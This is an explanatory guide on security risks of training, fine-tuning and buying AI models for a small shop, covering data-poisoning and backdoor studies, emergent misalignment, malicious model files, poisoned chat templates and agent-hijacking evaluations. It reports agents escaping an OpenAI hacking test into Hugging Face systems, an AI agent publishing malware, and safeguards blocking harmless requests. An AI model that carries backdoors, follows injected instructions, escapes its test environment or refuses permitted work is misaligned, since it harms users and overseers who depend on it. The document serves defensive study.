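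The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text, but this gave it no extra protection.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is closer to what the shop might do. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

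The study doesn't show that 250 documents can poison any model to do anything. The researchers tried only three numbers of poisoned documents, so the minimum could be well below 250 for this backdoor and far above it for others. Anthropic cautions in its summary of the study that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoors survive *post-training*, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text.

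*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier study, tested whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data. The researchers poisoned the initial training text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived when the poison made up 0.1% of the text, or roughly 500,000 documents. When a prompt contained an ordinary-looking trigger, the largest model produced the attacker's command about half the time. Over 32 attempts per prompt, it did so at least once for 92.7% of prompts. A rarer trigger worked at least once for only 10.5% of prompts.

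Hu and colleagues got no successes with 250 documents in any of the five settings they tried, though they ran each only once. This doesn't overturn the 2025 result, because they wanted a more complicated behaviour and measured it after post-training, but it suggests that the number of documents an attacker needs depends heavily on what the attacker wants.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of doing this through comments on web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of pages in a large public web archive. They then replaced real comments with planted ones in saved copies of pages, and 71.9% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text. Of the pages with surviving comments, 5.5% passed the filters that developers of one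 open model use to remove low-quality text.

chance of inclusion = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To get 250 poisoned pages into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013). Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated commenting. But their planted comments averaged about 38 words, while the poisoned documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might have much less effect than 250 of those documents.

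The evidence on model size is also mixed. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to prefer one brand over another. Larger models kept less of that preference after fine-tuning, with under 15% of the effect remaining at 1.3 billion parameters, compared with about 40% at 65 million. Hu and colleagues found the opposite for commands, with larger models more likely to obey the trigger. Both teams used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

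### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean examples to the training data can even make a backdoor work better. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, and it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists to the training data that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. The resulting model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

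The researchers think that because Michael's name and the number task always appear together in the poisoned lists, training can't separate their effects and tends to connect German with the task. The clean lists contain the same task without any link to German, which leaves the name as the best explanation. This experiment relied on both models starting from the same weights, but others didn't. In one, a small image classifier learned from 500 handwritten digits that had a white patch in the corner and the wrong label. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch made the patch cause the planted mistake 60.5% of the time, up from 9.8%.

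The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, as they would if a company added a batch of outside data to its own records for the same task. A trial model trained on the outside batch alone might show no problems. The company should therefore inspect each batch and also test the model trained on the final mixture.

### How fine-tuning weakens safety training

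Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests and give honest answers. Fine-tuning changes the weights that produce this behaviour. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that even harmless, widely used training data could weaken a model's safety training, though less than data chosen to weaken it.

In 2025, researchers found that training a model to do one narrow thing badly could make it behave badly in general, which they called *emergent misalignment*. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

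The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 20% of the time, and the original gave none. When one user complained about a husband, the fine-tuned model suggested hiring a hitman. GPT-4.1, a newer model, gave harmful answers about 50% of the time after fine-tuning. Other teams produced similar effects, with rates of up to 40%, by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports.

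Training on insecure code didn't make the model broadly misaligned when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the apparent intent behind an answer, since an assistant that secretly gives people dangerous code is probably malicious in other ways too. Later research supports this. One team found a pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthened the pattern, and unrelated questions then activated it.

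These rates aren't forecasts for a business, because the researchers selected the eight questions, most of the training sets were at least partly artificial, and every example in the original set was bad. The researchers acknowledge that their tests may not predict practical harm. The finding still matters to anyone who fine-tunes a model, because a developer who trained a model on code would have no reason to check it for bad medical advice.

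Several remedies have had some success:

- Suppressing the harmful pattern of activity during training can substantially reduce misalignment, but this requires access to the model's internals, which a customer of a hosted model doesn't normally have.
- Mixing in good examples helps. In one experiment, at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before misalignment appeared.
- A short period of extra training on good examples also reduced misalignment, even when those examples came from a different field.

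Adjusting how the training runs has been less useful. Betley and colleagues found no clear point at which stopping early would keep the new skill without the misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules but found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better.

Another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour. The model should then connect the behaviour with the instruction and behave well without it. Clarke and colleagues found a weakness when these examples are mixed with clean ones. They used examples in which an assistant cheats to satisfy a grader, under an instruction that told it only to pass the grading. After training on those examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated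 questions when given that instruction, about the same as before training. When the examples made up 20% of the mixture, the rate rose to 15.7%. The rate didn't rise under a normal instruction, so a team that tested only normal use would have missed the change.

### A fact in the weights has no access rules

Training a model on private data can be harmful even if nobody has poisoned the data. A database can check who is asking before it releases an address. A model can't do this with an address it has memorised, because every user's request runs through the same weights. The shop could instruct the model never to reveal addresses, but an attacker might be able to override that instruction with text of their own.

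With retrieval, the address stays in the database until ordinary code has checked the request.

| Task | If the fact is in the weights | If the system retrieves the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Show it to one customer only | No reliable method exists | Code checks the customer's identity before fetching it |
| Correct it | Retrain the model and test whether the old version has gone | Edit the record |
| Delete it | Retrain from a version that never learned it | Delete the record and its copies, including those in logs |
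| Find out who received it | Search all the model's outputs | Look up which requests fetched it |

Retrieval has this advantage only if the code applies the customer's permissions, as in the narrower drafting assistant, which receives only the relevant order.

A developer can test for memorisation by planting made-up details in the training data. Suppose the shop adds 20 emails from imaginary customers, each with a random six-digit reference number. After training, it gives the model the start of each email and ranks all one million possible numbers by the probability the model assigns them. If the model hasn't memorised the planted numbers, their average rank should be around 500,000. If most of them rank in the top ten, the model has probably memorised real customers' details as well. If the model is hosted and these probabilities aren't available, the shop can instead ask it to complete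 each email many times and look for the planted numbers.

### Differential privacy

A planted number can reveal memorisation but can't prove its absence. Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee by limiting how much any one record can affect the result of training. A training method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible resulting models:

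Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. If ε is 0.1, adding one person's record can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. That limit rises to about 2.7 times when ε is 1 and almost 3,000 times when ε is 8. The second number, δ (delta), is a small allowance for rare results that exceed the limit, and developers usually set it far below 1 divided by the number of records.

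The guarantee limits how well membership inference can work. Suppose an attack wrongly identifies 10% of the people outside the training data as members. If δ is zero, the formula sets a ceiling on the share of real members that the attack can identify:

| ε | Most members the attack can identify |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 74% |
| 8 | More than 99.9% |

Real attacks usually do worse than the theoretical limit, so a model with an ε of 8 may still resist them well, even though the mathematical guarantee is weak at that value.

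To achieve differential privacy, training software usually caps each example's effect on the weights and adds random noise to every adjustment. The noise hides individuals, but also rare patterns the model should learn. The shop's sorter might still recognise the thousands of questions about late parcels but fail to learn from the three emails about a phone charger catching fire.

Training large models with privacy protection has made them much less capable. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch with an ε of at most 2. Google judged it about as useful as models trained without privacy protection roughly five years earlier. The loss can be smaller with fine-tuning, because the model has already learned language from public text and needs to learn only a narrow task from the private records.

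Buyers should also ask what counts as one record. If ε is 1 for each email, a customer who has written 30 emails has a combined ε of up to 30, which is practically no guarantee. Differential privacy also doesn't protect a secret that appears in many people's records. If 500 emails mention the same staff discount code, the model can learn the code without depending on any one email.

### Keeping the weights from thieves

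Someone who steals a model's weights gains everything they could get through model extraction and can also search the weights for memorised data. The weights therefore need at least as much protection as the most sensitive data used to train them.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers that each should withstand:

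1. amateurs
2. professional criminals looking for easy targets
3. organised crime groups and insiders
4. routine operations by leading state hacking organisations
5. the top-priority operations of the most capable of those organisations.

Levels 4 and 5 are meant for companies whose models a foreign government might want. An intelligence agency is unlikely to try to steal an email sorter, so the shop could aim for level 2 and add some protection against insiders, since an employee who leaves on bad terms could copy the model file in seconds. The National Cyber Security Centre advises developers to apply least privilege to the training environment, log access to it, and keep a digital signature or fingerprint of each trained model so that they can detect whether someone has replaced it. It also suggests thinking carefully before announcing which open-weight model a system builds on, because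 attackers can use the public version to prepare their attacks.

If the shop fine-tunes a hosted model, the provider keeps the weights, and the shop mainly has to protect its account. A thief with the access key could use the fine-tuned model and might also be able to download the training file. Downloading the file is worse because the thief could read the training data directly instead of having to extract it from the model.

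### Tests to repeat after each run

The National Cyber Security Centre warns that retraining can make a model lose correct behaviour, so the shop could run the same tests on the old and new versions before each release.

| Test | Material | Reason to stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 500 recent emails kept out of training | More errors, or a missed safety report |
| Refusals | 100 requests that the model should refuse | The new version accepts requests that the old one refused |
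| Behaviour outside the job | Unrelated questions, some of them laid out like the training emails | Harmful or dishonest advice |
| Memorisation | The openings of the planted emails | The model supplies the planted numbers |
| Prompt injection | Known hostile emails and new variations | Attacks succeed more often |
| Hidden cues | Results grouped by product, sender, employee and unusual phrases | One group gets different treatment for no good reason |

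Betley and colleagues found more misalignment when an unrelated question was laid out like the training data. Some models that had seemed well behaved gave harmful answers when asked to answer in the form of code.

Tests like these are good at finding common problems but much worse at finding backdoors. If a model gave harmful answers 20% of the time, the chance of seeing none in 20 independent answers would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one email in 1,000, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of not containing it. The shop should therefore keep earlier versions of both the model and its training data, so that it can return to a version it trusts and work out what changed.

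### Fine-tuning on the shop's old emails

Suppose the shop wants to fine-tune a model on 10,000 past exchanges so that its drafts sound like the shop's best employees. Outsiders wrote half the text, but staff wrote the replies that the model would learn to imitate. To plant a backdoor, a fraudster would have to get staff to write the wanted replies, for example by putting the same odd phrase in 250 honest refund claims that staff would approve. At $10 an order, that would cost $2,500 before refunds, and the checks in the refund service would still apply to the resulting model, so the fraudster would do better to make a false claim about a broken mug.

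An employee could influence the model more, because one person may have written 1,500 of the replies. The National Cyber Security Centre recommends limiting how much of a dataset any single labeller can influence, and the shop could similarly cap the number of examples from each employee. Capping examples from each customer would also help, though a determined attacker could use several addresses.

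Honest mistakes are more likely than sabotage. For example, 300 of the old replies might have wrongly told customers that they couldn't return sale items. These replies would make up only 3% of the data, compared with the 75% needed in the insecure-code experiment, so they are unlikely to make the model malicious. But the model could easily learn the false policy. Adding thousands of correct replies about other products wouldn't necessarily help, because "sale item" would still reliably predict the wrong answer. Staff need to check the replies against the current policy and correct or remove the bad ones.

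Privacy is the bigger problem. The emails contain addresses, phone numbers and sometimes accounts of illness or bereavement. Before training, the shop can replace names, addresses and order numbers with placeholders such as "[customer name]", which code fills in after the model writes a draft. Automatic replacement will miss some details, and a sentence such as "I'm the only vet in the village" can identify its writer without a name. Staff should read the selected examples, so there is good reason to use 1,000 carefully chosen exchanges instead of all 10,000.

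The sorter carries less risk because it can output only the name of a queue, even if it has memorised an address. Its model file would still need protection. For drafts, it is safer to use fine-tuning to teach tone and layout, and to fetch the facts about each order when the customer writes. If a customer then asks the shop to delete their order history, the shop can delete the records without retraining the model.

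## What risks come with using someone else's model?

A shop that uses someone else's model inherits everything the original developer put into it, even if the shop fine-tunes it. The other risks depend on where the model runs. A downloaded model comes as files from a stranger, and opening them may run malicious code on the shop's computer. A hosted model avoids that risk because it runs on the provider's computers, but the shop has to send customers' emails to the provider, which can also change, limit or withdraw the model.

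### Files that run code when they load

Many developers share models in *pickle*, a file format built into the programming language Python. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding whatever the developer saved, and the computer carries them out as it loads the file. The instructions can run functions already installed on the computer, including ones that execute any code in the file. *Pickle Scanning*, a guide from Hugging Face, which runs the largest public repository of models, demonstrates this with a file that stores a sentence. After someone adds an instruction to the file, loading it prints a taunt and then returns the original sentence. An attacker could use the same method to copy the shop's passwords and still deliver a working model.

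Hugging Face designed the Safetensors format as a replacement that leaves out the instructions. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes a file as a simple header followed by raw numbers, so the computer has nothing to run. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that Hugging Face and two partners paid for an outside audit, which found no critical flaw that would let a file execute code. The secure-by-design campaign asks for this kind of fix, which removes a whole class of flaw.

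Pickle is becoming less common in new models but hasn't disappeared. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Comparing the two figures exaggerates the decline, because the later count leaves out older models that people still download.

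Someone who needs a pickle file can open it with a restricted loader, which allows only approved functions. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 repositories that offered models only as pickle files, and found that PyTorch's restricted loader would have rejected at least one model in 15.4% of them. Some software libraries turn off the restriction so that their models will load.

The alternative is a scanner, which looks for suspicious instructions without running them. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. About a third of the pickle files on Hugging Face with a scan result carried a "caution" label, and people soon learn to ignore a warning they see that often. The researchers' own scanner caught all 92 malicious models in a test set they had built and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones.

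Scanners also miss some malicious files. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a supposed language model that contained no weights, only a 10-kilobyte pickle file that gave an attacker remote control of the computer. The fake model stayed online for three days in March 2026 and was downloaded 108 times. Hugging Face's scanners had either found no issue or not finished checking. A real language model takes up at least hundreds of megabytes, so the file's size alone should have made people suspicious.

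### A fake privacy filter

The shop plans to remove names and addresses from emails before a model reads them. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model for that purpose. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a fake version soon appeared with a copy of the original's description.

The security company HiddenLayer spotted the fake repository on 7 May (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). It had reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Those numbers were almost certainly inflated, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two automatic patterns.

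The attack didn't depend on a dangerous file format. The description told users to run a script, which worked like this on a Windows computer:

1. The script displayed fake training output, so that it looked like an ordinary model loader.
2. A function whose name suggested a routine file check fetched a command from a public website and ran it in a hidden window.
3. The command downloaded a program that collected saved passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots, and sent them to the attacker.

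The harmful command was on another website, so the attacker could change it without touching the repository, and a scan of the repository would not have detected it. HiddenLayer advised victims to wipe the computer and replace every password stored on it. Hugging Face removed the fake, but HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a nearly identical script, all uploaded two weeks earlier.

Criminals can now automate this work. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model that an AI agent published in November. Its code ran if the user switched on an option to trust code supplied with the model. When it tested the attack on its own computer, the agent published its own passwords. The security company JFrog found no sign of any other victim.

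An attacker who broke into a model repository such as Hugging Face could place a malicious file under a trusted developer's name. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's hacking test in July 2026 got into Hugging Face. The Stack reports that they ran code through the company's software for processing datasets, then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruders altered public models. OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement on 21 July, according to Fortune (2026).

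### Hidden instructions in a chat template

Safetensors makes the weights safe to load, but a language model usually also comes with a *chat template*, a small program that arranges the operator's instructions and the user's message into the text the model reads. Whoever controls the template can add text that the user never sees.

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned 3.27 million public repositories on 26 November and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. In some, a trigger phrase in the user's message made the model's template insert a fake instruction for an agent to download and run a script. In others, the template instructed the model to begin every answer with a command for the user to run. That command unpacked a malicious program from the end of the model's own file, which the loading software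 does not read.

These models used GGUF, a format popular with people who run models on their own computers. Safetensors software rejects a file with extra data at the end, but a Safetensors model can also come with a poisoned template. The scan found five such models among 3.27 million, or about one in 650,000, but it couldn't count fakes that Hugging Face had already removed. One attacker uploaded the models first and added the harmful templates later, so a shop that checked its download and then allowed automatic updates could still have received a harmful template.

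If the shop downloads a model, it should:

- reach the repository through a link on the developer's own website and compare the account name carefully
- accept weights only in a format that can't run code, and refuse any scripts that come with them
- compare the chat template with the original developer's version
- open the files first on an isolated computer that holds no passwords and has no internet connection
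- record the exact version and a digital fingerprint of each file, and turn off automatic updates.

### Why a clean scan can't rule out a backdoor

A model file that is safe to open can still contain a model built to give wrong outputs when someone alters the input in a certain way. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate on every test the bank runs, but it also approves anyone who makes the right small change to their application, such as to the last digits of the loan amount. The company secretly sells applicants instructions for making that change.

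The researchers proved that a dishonest developer can do this to any classifier, a model that assigns inputs to categories. Their method uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone with the matching public key can check.

1. The developer trains an honest model and creates a pair of keys.
2. The developer adds a check, using the public key, to the model. If small details of an input form a valid signature for the rest of it, the model gives the answer the developer wants.
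3. For every other input, the model gives its honest answer.

In the shop, the signature could look like a long reference number at the bottom of an email. None of the 20,000 genuine emails a month would contain a valid signature by chance. Without the secret key, nobody could find even one email that the honest and altered models sort differently, however many they tried. Seeing signed emails wouldn't help an outsider forge new ones.

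That proof covers people who can only query the model. Someone who inspected the weights might notice the added check. But for two simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even full access to the weights and training data wouldn't help someone detect the tampering. In these cases, the dishonest developer follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Both results rest on standard assumptions in cryptography, and the second doesn't cover large language models.

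The bank could train the model a little more to try to destroy the backdoor, but the signature version can survive this. It could add random noise to each application, but this works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change. It could also demand proof that the company trained the model correctly, including how it chose random numbers. The researchers consider this feasible when the company supplies only computing power, and much harder when it also supplies the expertise.

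Detection can still catch less careful attackers. In April 2024, Anthropic reported that a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to predict when a planted backdoor was about to act, with an AUC above 0.99. The researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, and other backdoors may be harder to detect. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner that works without the trigger being known in advance. Models tend to memorise poisoned examples, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of them and tests which fragments change its behaviour. The researchers tried it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It requires access to the model's weights and works best on backdoors that always produce the same output.

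A positive result from such a scanner is a good reason to reject a model. The shop still needs the checks in its refund service, because a negative result is weaker evidence.

### Where the shop's data goes

The shop's main worry with a hosted model is the data it sends. Staff may send more than intended. Bloomberg reported in May 2023 that Samsung had banned ChatGPT and similar tools after engineers put confidential source code into ChatGPT. A program that processes emails automatically has no user to confirm each transfer, so it should remove unnecessary details before sending anything to the model.

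A provider may keep the text it receives for longer than its published policy states. In May 2025, the court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. The requirement to keep new data ended that September. OpenAI said the order didn't affect API customers with a zero-retention agreement, because it never stored their data. In November, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Because a court order can override a deletion schedule, it is safer if the provider never stores the text.

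A security failure at the provider can also expose the data it stores. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported the problem, but outsiders can't know whether anyone had already copied the data.

A provider's suppliers hold data too. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had stolen data from Mixpanel, which provided web analytics for its API customer site. The data included customers' names and email addresses but no prompts, passwords or API keys. A fraudster could use these details to send the shop a convincing fake message about its account.

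The software that connects a model to other services is another weak point. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that an unofficial connector for the email service Postmark had started sending its developer a hidden copy of every email. The previous 15 versions had behaved normally, so a careful review before installation would not have found the problem. Connectors can also influence an agent's choices. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents select tools with persuasive descriptions more often, even misleading ones.

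The shop can avoid this risk by having its own program send emails, without a connector. If it needs one, it should stay on a fixed version, review each update, and block connections to unfamiliar addresses.

### Outages, changes and withdrawn models

A fault at OpenAI disrupted ChatGPT and the API for much of 10 June 2025. A slight decline in a model's quality is harder to notice than an outage, because the model still returns answers that look normal.

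In September 2025, Anthropic explained that three faults in its infrastructure had lowered the quality of Claude's answers over several weeks. In the worst hour, one of them affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Many providers let customers choose a dated version of a model, which is called *version pinning*. Pinning protects against planned updates, but it wouldn't have prevented these faults because they arose in the systems that ran the model.

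Providers also retire pinned versions. In April 2025, OpenAI gave developers three months' notice that it would remove GPT-4.5 Preview from its API. That is enough time for the shop to test a replacement if someone there reads the notice.

A supplier can also withdraw access within days for commercial reasons. In June 2025, the coding company Windsurf said Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice before cutting most of its direct access to several Claude models. At the time, OpenAI had reportedly agreed to buy Windsurf. A small shop is unlikely to be caught up in a dispute like that.

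Safety measures can limit access too. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. This may be reasonable for requests that could help an attacker, but safeguards also flag harmless requests by mistake. A customer who asked the shop which cleaning products are dangerous to mix could get a worse answer as a result. The shop should therefore record which model answered each email, if the provider reveals it, and include some harmless emails that sound dangerous in its tests.

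A hosted model's safeguards may block requests from companies investigating an attack. After its breach, Hugging Face advised security teams to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own computers. The Stack quotes two reasons: to avoid this "guardrail lockout" and to keep stolen credentials and other evidence in-house.

### The US government's tests of DeepSeek

Models differ in how easily an attacker can take control of them. In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, which are popular partly because anyone can download them. The evaluation compared them with American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

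One set of tests measured *agent hijacking*, which is indirect prompt injection against an agent. Agents came across malicious instructions while working on ordinary tasks in a simulated environment. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. In a separate test, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common technique for getting around safety training, compared with 8% for the American models.

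The shop can't tell from the ratio how much risk it would face. If it gets ten hostile emails a month, multiplying a 1% success rate by 12 raises the monthly chance of at least one successful attack from 10% to 72%, while multiplying a 0.1% rate by 12 raises it from 1% to 11%. Either increase could matter if the model can pay refunds, but neither matters much if it only picks a queue for each email.

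In its evaluation, CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, while hosted American models may come with extra filters, which could explain part of the gap. This matters less to an organisation that would run the weights itself, because it wouldn't have those filters either. The tests also couldn't show how DeepSeek's own hosted service handles data.

Eric Hartford, who develops open-weight models, objected that CAISI presented weak resistance to attack as a national security threat, although it had found no backdoor or secret transmission of data. The evaluation also had a political purpose. The government had instructed CAISI to assess Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". This political purpose is a good reason to want independent tests, though it isn't evidence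 that the numbers are wrong.

The results are also more than a year old, and DeepSeek has released newer models since, so the shop shouldn't use the results to rank today's products. It can still copy the method by testing every model it is considering with the same hostile emails.

### What to ask a provider

NCSC and its partners advise organisations to hold suppliers to the same security standards they apply to their own software. Some organisations are also legally required to check their suppliers. The shop could start with these questions.

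| Question | Failure it guards against | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who has tested the security of the model and the service, and what did they find? | A model that is easy to hijack, or a provider that is easy to break into | A recent outside audit, and prompt injection results that explain the attacks used |
| What data do you keep, where, for how long, and do you train on it? | Leaks, court demands, and customers' details in a future model | Little or no retention, no training on the shop's data, and a list of suppliers that receive it |
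| Can we pin an exact version? | An update that changes the assistant's behaviour overnight | Dated versions with a guaranteed minimum life |
| How much notice do you give before changing, limiting or withdrawing a model? | A rushed replacement | Several months in writing, including for changes to safeguards |
| How soon will you report a breach or a serious fault? | Customers finding out before the shop does | A deadline in hours or days that also covers the provider's suppliers |
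| How do we leave? | Being unable to switch when the service or price gets worse | Export of the shop's data, confirmation of deletion, and no long minimum term |

A shop that spends $200 a month won't be able to negotiate a provider's terms. It can only compare several providers' standard terms and choose the best. Those terms often limit compensation to roughly what the customer paid over the past year, which is $2,400 here, but the shop estimated that a breach at its provider would cost $50,000 to $400,000.

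The shop also can't verify most of what the provider tells it. It can't confirm that the provider has deleted an email, see which of the provider's employees can read its data, or inspect what the model learned from. An audit report shows that someone checked certain controls during a certain period, but the shop has to read it to find out whether it covers the service it is buying. The shop also has to trust the provider about which model it is using, because it sees only the answers.

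The shop can watch for changes in accuracy. For example, staff could check a fresh random sample of 500 sorted emails each month. A model that is 96% accurate would make about 20 errors, and the count would usually vary between 12 and 28 by chance. If it reached 40, the model or the emails would almost certainly have changed. A fall in accuracy to 95% would mean about 25 errors, which the shop couldn't distinguish from chance variation in a single month.

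### Switching to a second model

*Failover* means switching to a backup when the main service fails. The shop's program might send an email to the main model, wait 20 seconds for a reply, try once more, and then use a model from another provider. NCSC and its partners advise organisations to be ready to switch critical systems to a backup, including when a supplier no longer meets their security requirements.

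If a shop relies on one provider that is unavailable 0.5% of the time, it loses about 3.6 hours of service a month. If it can also use a second provider with the same downtime, and the two fail independently, both are down together for only about a minute a month (0.005 × 0.005 × 43,200 minutes). But the two may share a supplier whose failure affects both. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, cut off many users of ChatGPT and Claude at the same time.

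A prompt that works with one model may fail with another. The main model might output "returns", as instructed, while the backup outputs "This email belongs in returns", which the program rejects because it isn't one of the six queue names. The backup may also be easier to hijack, its provider may not filter hostile text, and it may refuse different requests. An attacker could force a switch to the weaker model by flooding the main one with long emails.

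The shop therefore has to run its accuracy, refusal and prompt injection tests on the backup too, and repeat them whenever either model changes. The backup should have the same limits on data and actions as the main model. The shop also needs to vet the backup's provider as carefully as the main one, because that provider will receive customers' emails during an outage.

This work may cost more than it saves. The shop receives about 667 emails on an average day. The model misroutes about 27 of them, and the written rules would misroute about 80. A full-day outage would therefore cause about 53 extra errors, which would cost about $160 at $3 each. If retesting a second model takes five hours every three months at $60 an hour, it costs $1,200 a year, as much as seven or eight full-day outages. The shop would do better to fall back on its rules for sorting and have staff write replies.

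It will eventually need a second model, though, because providers withdraw old versions. Trying one each year on its existing test emails would show which prompts need rewriting before a provider sets a deadline.

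## How should a team choose between training, fine-tuning and buying access?

A team can get a model in five ways, which differ in who sees the data, how much work they take and how hard they are to abandon. The table compares them for the shop, assuming it would run an open-weight model on a rented processor. The costs are illustrative.

| Route | Who sees the data | Who can change the behaviour | What the output can do | Staff needed | Cost a month | Ease of leaving |
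|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained for the task | The shop | The shop, and people whose emails it trains on | Name one of six queues | A developer who can train and test a model | A few dollars, plus labelling and retraining | Easy, because the shop owns the model and the examples |
| Fine-tuned open-weight model | The shop and the company that rents out the processor | The original developer before the download, then the shop and the writers of its examples | Contain any text | A developer who can train models, and somebody to run the server | $1,460, plus staff | Fairly easy, but a new model needs tuning again |
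| Unmodified open-weight model | The shop and the company that rents out the processor | The original developer before the download, then the shop | Contain any text | Somebody to run and secure the server | $1,460, plus staff | Easy, apart from retesting |
| Hosted model | The shop, the provider and the provider's suppliers | The provider, and the shop through its instructions | Contain any text | A developer | $120 to $200 | Easy at first, harder once the instructions suit one model |
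| Hosted model fine-tuned through its provider | The shop, the provider and its suppliers, including the training examples | The provider, the shop and the writers of its examples | Contain any text | A developer, and staff to choose and check examples | Usage fees, plus a charge for training | Hard, because the tuned model usually stays with the provider |

### Why a narrow output is safer

A classifier trained for the shop's inbox has six possible outputs. An attacker who controls every word of an email, and even knows the model's weights, can still only choose which queue the email lands in. The classifier can misroute a complaint, but it can't write out a customer's address or order a refund. The shop therefore knows the worst outcome before testing, which it can never know with a model that writes free text.

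This depends on what the rest of the software does with the answer. If the payment software pays every claim in a queue called "approved refunds", an answer that names that queue triggers a refund.

The risk also depends on what the model can read. Suppose the shop used a language model to sort emails into six queues and also let it search the order records. An attacker could send an email instructing the model to choose the queue according to another customer's address, and might learn the queue from the automatic acknowledgement. Each choice among six queues carries log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits of information, so 1,000 such emails could in principle leak about 320 characters, enough for several addresses. A model that sorts emails should therefore have access only to the email it is sorting.

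A narrow output is a weaker reason to train a model than it was until recently. Code can discard any answer from a language model that isn't one of the six queue names, and several companies sell *typed decision models*, which accept a text, a question and a list of allowed answers, and return a probability for each answer. TypeSafe's Jev is one example. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes a similar service, which offers processing in the US or the EU, and suggests using it to route requests. The shop can limit the output to the six queue names with any of the five routes, but using a hosted model still means sending customers' emails to an outside company.

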